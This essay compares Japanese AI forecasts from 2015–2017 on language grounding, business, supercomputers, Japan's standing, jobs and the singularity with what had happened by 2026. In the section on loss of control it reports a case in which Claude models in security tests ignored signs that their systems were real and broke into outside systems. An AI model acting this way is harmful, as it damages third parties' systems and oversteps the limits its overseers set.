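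More data may not be enough, because robots have different bodies, a problem Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University raised with a science ministry panel in April 2024. Matsuo's slides from May 2024 give some grounds for optimism. Models trained on the combined RT-X data did better than models trained on the separate collections, and transferred to some extent between robots of different shapes.

Ogata also argued that training text mixes fact and fiction, and that a model can repeat that mixture in conversation without consequences. He quoted a Japanese saying that fire feels cool to someone who has cleared their mind, and added that the person would burn to death.

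### Two readings of the record

One reading is that language never needed grounding. The linguist Koji Kawahara argued in 2025 that symbol grounding is not a problem for LLMs, and not a very important one for how people acquire language. LLMs strongly support the first claim, if the question is whether a program can translate, summarise and answer questions, but they support the second much less. The child-language researcher wrote that generative AI and children learn language in opposite ways in every respect, so the success of AI is little evidence of what children need.

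The other reading is that LLMs do have grounding, but get it second-hand. In *ChatGPT等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models actually get right?"), Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025) rejected the comparison with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding any of it. Yuan preferred the comparison with Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things but can still learn something about the things from them. He argued that, given enough sentences about tables and hunger, a model can build an approximate picture of how people deal with objects and sensations. In a 2023 paper he had been more skeptical, arguing that effective use of language must be embodied and that existing LLMs were unsuitable as a means for people to talk to robots.

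The second-hand reading is more convincing because it explains why training on text can help a robot, which would be puzzling if text held nothing about the physical world. Google built RT-2, one of the models in the RT-X project, by taking a model that had already learned from text and pictures on the web and training it to output robot movements. When someone told a robot running RT-2 to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a plastic dinosaur, using knowledge of extinction that the model had learned from the web rather than from moving toys around.

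On this reading, a weaker form of Matsuo's premise about meaning still holds. Somebody had to see the garden and use the telescope, but not necessarily the machine. It also makes sense that robots would lag, because people often write that they fetched a telescope but almost never write how hard each finger pressed on it.

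## What was expected by 2025 for business, computing power, Japan and the singularity

The publisher's description offers an early look at 2025 but contains no forecasts, and neither do the few chapter headings in the library's record. The checkable predictions come from what Matsuo, Shimizu and other Japanese writers on AI published elsewhere, mostly between 2015 and 2017. These show what people in and around Shimizu's circle expected, but not necessarily what the book said.

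### Business

Chapter 2, on business, probably starts with the free deep learning toolkits of the four big IT companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu had all released one by October 2016, so it hardly matters which four Shimizu meant.

Free toolkits greatly helped small firms like Shimizu's. They already contained the code that calculates how the error changes with each weight, so a programmer could describe the layers, supply the examples and start training. The big companies kept their data and computers, and they competed hard for researchers. Shimizu wrote in *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were paying a lot for the few people who knew the field.

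The toolkits are still free in 2026, but the trained model has become the valuable part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest public models and do not release the weights. Free software has let any company build its own programs to spot faulty parts in photographs, as a manager might have concluded in 2016, but not the assistants that office workers now use.

Matsuo explained why he expected AI to have a large effect on business in an interview for *人工知能の近未来* ("The near future of AI", 2015), a collection of expert opinions from the Japanese policy institute NIRA. He compared the situation with 1995, when the internet reached the public, and expected new dominant companies to appear. He thought that once a single technology such as image recognition became overwhelmingly good, industries everywhere would find very profitable uses for it.

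New dominant companies did appear. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, though its commercial success came from language rather than images. The benefits to business have come more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% only among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

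This is slow by Matsuo's own comparison, because most American companies were online by 2006, eleven years after his starting point. But the comparison is a little unfair, because in 2015 a company needed its own data and a specialist to get anything from deep learning. Most companies could do little with it until chatbots arrived at the end of 2022.

Adoption was slow at first in Japan too. IPA's *AI白書2019* ("AI White Paper 2019") collected more than 250 examples of AI in use, but found that practical use had hardly spread beyond a few leading industries. IPA wanted staff to understand AI better and executives to commit to it. If IPA was right that both were needed, better algorithms alone would not have produced Matsuo's oil fields.

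### Computing power

The book's unnamed supercomputer researcher may be Motoaki Saito, who ran the PEZY group of companies and often spoke about AI, but nothing in the library's record connects him with the book. His forecasts are still worth checking because they were the most ambitious by a Japanese supercomputer builder at the time.

Saito's slides for a March 2017 symposium show how many of the world's 500 fastest computers each country had. The figures come from the TOP500 list, which ranks machines twice a year by their speed on a standard set of equations. Saito predicted that China would soon have more of these computers than the United States, Europe and Japan combined.

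| TOP500 list | China | United States | Saito's forecast for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 37 | 233 | |
| June 2016 | 168 | 165 | |
| November 2016 | 171 | 171 | |
| June 2017 | 160 | 169 | 200 or more |
| June 2018 | 206 | 124 | 300 or more |

China pulled well ahead of the United States, but far more slowly than Saito expected. He was projecting a jump that had already stopped. In his own figures, China gained 131 places in the year to June 2016 and then only three in the next five months. He was right to worry about Japan, whose count fell from 40 to 27 over the same period.

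His plans for Japanese machines were just as bold. An essay that IPA published around 2016 reported that the PEZY group intended to build a computer 100 times as fast as Japan's K computer by 2020. The K had taken more than five years and over 100 billion yen to develop. PEZY had developed its own machines far faster and for far less money, and they took the top three places in a 2015 ranking by performance per watt. But PEZY's biggest machine, Gyoukou, reached about 19 petaflops (19 thousand trillion calculations a second) in November 2017, less than twice the K's speed.

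The government's successor to the K did much better. Saito's slides give its target as 100 times the K's speed in 2022. The machine, later named Fugaku, topped the TOP500 list in June 2020 and reached 442 petaflops on the standard test that November, 42 times the K's 10.5 petaflops nine years earlier. This was well short of the target speed, but it came two years before the target date.

The IPA essay based its expectations on Moore's law, in the version that says the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. Over t months, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of

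2^(t/d)

With d = 18 months, computing power grows by a factor of 2^(120/18), or about 100, in ten years and about 10 billion in fifty, which matches the essay's figures. Fugaku's 42-fold gain over the K in nine years is one doubling every 20 months, close to the rule's 18. Fugaku cost about 130 billion yen, not much more than the K, so most of the gain came from better technology.

AI computing has grown about twice as fast as that. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in five years instead of ten.

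However, the two rates measure different things. Moore's law describes what a fixed budget buys, whereas Epoch AI's figure also rises when companies buy more chips, and they have bought a great many. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of that went on AI, but the total is more than 400 times the cost of Fugaku.

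Anyone who reasoned from Moore's law in 2016 was therefore right that computing power would grow exponentially, but underestimated how much of it would go to AI. Saito was counting machines by country, in a list where national laboratories hold many of the top places, but the growth that mattered for AI happened in the data centres of a few private companies.

### Japan's chances

Matsuo and Shimizu disagreed about Japan partly because they looked at the same professors and drew opposite conclusions.

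Matsuo's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an article about a comeback for Japanese manufacturing, placed Japan in a "second pack" well behind the United States, Baidu and the best universities in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. But Matsuo thought Japan had plenty of people in the field. The students of the Fifth Generation project had become professors and were teaching the next generation. JSAI had 3,000 members, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the international society, whereas in most computing fields the Japanese society was a tenth the size of the international one. He told NIRA that Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained engineers who could put deep learning into practice.

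Two years later Shimizu described those professors as the problem. He wrote that they had spent their careers on what he called second-generation AI and were little better than novices at deep learning, yet they decided what the new programmes would do. The specialists also disagreed with one another, so institutes didn't know what to fund. He claimed that hardly any Japanese university or research organisation had a dedicated deep learning researcher.

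That last claim is exaggerated, since Okatani had published a textbook on the subject in 2015 and Matsuo was teaching it in Tokyo. But Shimizu was right that a society's membership is a poor measure of expertise in one new method. The government's new AI research centre also drew on a small group of researchers. Dentsu-ho, a magazine published by the advertising company Dentsu, reported in 2015 that the centre was meant to bring together leading researchers scattered across universities and institutes. The centre's visiting researchers included Matsuo and Hiroshi Yamakawa of Dwango, where Shimizu also held a post.

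Matsuo's figure of two years was far too low. In its 2019 white paper, IPA still put Japan well behind the United States and China. In spring 2024, Masashi Sugiyama, who heads the AI centre at the national research institute RIKEN, said that Japan had started late and was catching up. Matsuo had held roughly the same view nine years earlier.

In 2026 the strongest public models come from American companies and the best open-weight models from Chinese ones. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Japanese developers have built respectable models on a smaller scale. Preferred Networks, which Shimizu had singled out and Matsuo had called a star prospect, trained the PLaMo family of language models, and the telephone company NTT sells a compact model called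 tsuzumi. A group of universities and companies used Fugaku to train a model with 13 billion weights on about 380 billion tokens, roughly a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that former Google researchers helped found in 2023, has done more original work, including a system that carries out machine learning research and writes up the results.

The Japan Times quoted Matsuo in 2016 as saying only that Japan had a great chance. Even if Japan missed that chance, it may still have had one, so his conclusion is harder to test than his reasons for it.

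One expectation was that Japan would face no language barrier, because AI depends on algorithms, not language. This was right in a narrow sense, since the transformer works for Japanese as well as for English. But a language model also needs text, and the web holds far more English than Japanese. The lack of a barrier has also helped foreign companies. American internet services had to hire Japanese staff and learn local habits, which gave companies such as Dwango some protection at home, but an American chatbot works well in Japanese from launch.

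He also expected Japan to repeat its past success in building new technology into products and selling them, and he listed sensors, security, logistics and robotics as promising fields. This followed from his view that machines would master movement before language. Because robots have lagged, Japan's strength in robotics hasn't been properly tested yet and may still prove valuable. AI chips, which he didn't list, have been the most important hardware in the meantime.

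Matsuo thought the 1982 proposal for the Fifth Generation project had the right goal, but at a time when there was no web and far too little data. The proposal set out to raise the productivity of office workers by using images and sounds as well as text. That goal is closer to what companies now buy LLMs for than his own hopes for a revival of manufacturing.

Shimizu's complaint about universities explains part of Japan's position but probably not most of it. He wrote in 2017 that Europe was racing ahead along with China and the United States. Europe had excellent deep learning researchers and still doesn't make the leading models. Both Europe and Japan lacked companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips.

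### Jobs

The IPA essay warned that AI would replace nearly half of existing jobs, including some work of doctors and lawyers, citing Oxford research. In 2013, Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were assessing what machines could technically do, and didn't predict how many jobs would be lost.

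The mathematician Noriko Arai made a more careful forecast in the NIRA collection. She directed a project in which a program took practice versions of Japanese university entrance exams. It scored about 50 in each subject on the scale Japanese schools use, which has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. With a good choice of subjects, it had an 80% chance of getting into 80% of private universities.

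Arai used that score to judge how AI might affect jobs. She had expected the program to reach 53, which beats about 62% of candidates, and thought AI might then take no more than about 30% of white-collar jobs. She thought society would look different if the score passed 55 or came close to 60, which beats about 84% of candidates. She doubted that deep learning would ever grasp meaning, because she saw it as similar to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that reduces data to a few main patterns.

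Arai was wrong about the limits of deep learning, as models can now solve mathematics problems from the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. Yet far fewer office jobs have disappeared than her reasoning would suggest. Call centres are among the most exposed workplaces, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. It may fall further. But exam scores have been a poor guide to how many workers employers will do without, probably because few jobs consist of answering questions that someone else has already written out clearly.

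### The singularity and loss of control

The publisher's description and the few published headings don't mention the singularity, though the book may well discuss it. It was a topic in Japan at the time. Saito's companies named the singularity as their goal. They expected a "pre-singularity" first, when supercomputers would help solve problems of energy, food, medicine, security and natural disasters. The IPA essay says each important invention shortens the wait for the next, and describes school pupils' online debates about the singularity as encouraging.

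Matsuo was much more sceptical in 2015. He described AI as a subsystem of human society, in which people set a goal and the AI finds a good way to reach it. He concluded that people would use AI and never the other way round. Even if AI surpassed the human brain, he found it hard to imagine a singularity in which "AI builds AI".

That scenario now looks much less far-fetched. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Matsuo treated being a tool and building AI as alternatives, but AI is doing this work as a tool, because the people who set its goals asked it to help build better AI.

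People still decide when to train the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Progress is therefore not beyond human control in the way the singularity implies, although AI is clearly speeding it up.

Setting an AI's goal also does less to keep people in control than it seemed to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. In these cases they were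 pursuing the goal they had been given, not one of their own, but with too little caution.

Osamu Sakura, who studies science and society at the University of Tokyo, came closer to this in the NIRA collection. He saw no reason to assume that AI would be humanity's enemy, but warned that a trivial slip could by chance lead to a major accident. The 2026 incidents also started with a slip, though they were much less serious than the accident he warned about.

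Other Japanese researchers have since moved away from seeing AI as a tool. In *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social change brought about by the coexistence of people and AI", 2024), Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University argued that the age of tool-like AI was ending. He expected a shift to autonomous, general-purpose AI, which would have purposes to act on and judge situations without detailed instructions. He wrote that such systems might one day make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, but that people would have to take care not to lose control of them.

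A speaker at a June 2025 seminar at Japan's Ministry of Finance said in the slides that AI researchers are nearly always right about what will happen but nearly always predict it will happen later than it does. The speaker suggested reading a forecast of ten years as three. The main exception was getting real robots to move like people.

The rule fits Matsuo's record well, since language came early and robots late, but it is much too strong as a general law. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and the first two AI booms ended because results came later than researchers had promised. The correction works for the decade or so before 2025, when spending on computing rose much faster than forecasters had assumed. Whether it will work for the newer forecasts in the same slides depends on whether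 spending keeps rising faster than forecasters assume. In those forecasts, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, gave 5 to 20 years for AI with general human-level ability, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, gave several years to ten and doubted that LLMs alone would be enough.

### Shimizu since 2022

Shimizu has kept writing for general readers. In 2023 he published two books on generative AI, *検索から生成へ* ("From search to generation") and *教養としての生成AI* ("Generative AI as general education").

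In his 2017 article, Shimizu thought Japan was held back by a lack of people with a rare technical skill. In his 2026 interview about programming with AI, he expected technical skill to matter less for engineers than being human. He was talking about different skills, and the few companies that train the largest models still compete for specialists. But most Japanese firms never needed to train such a model. For them the shortage has eased in a way he didn't predict in 2017, because they can now rent models built by others, mostly abroad.
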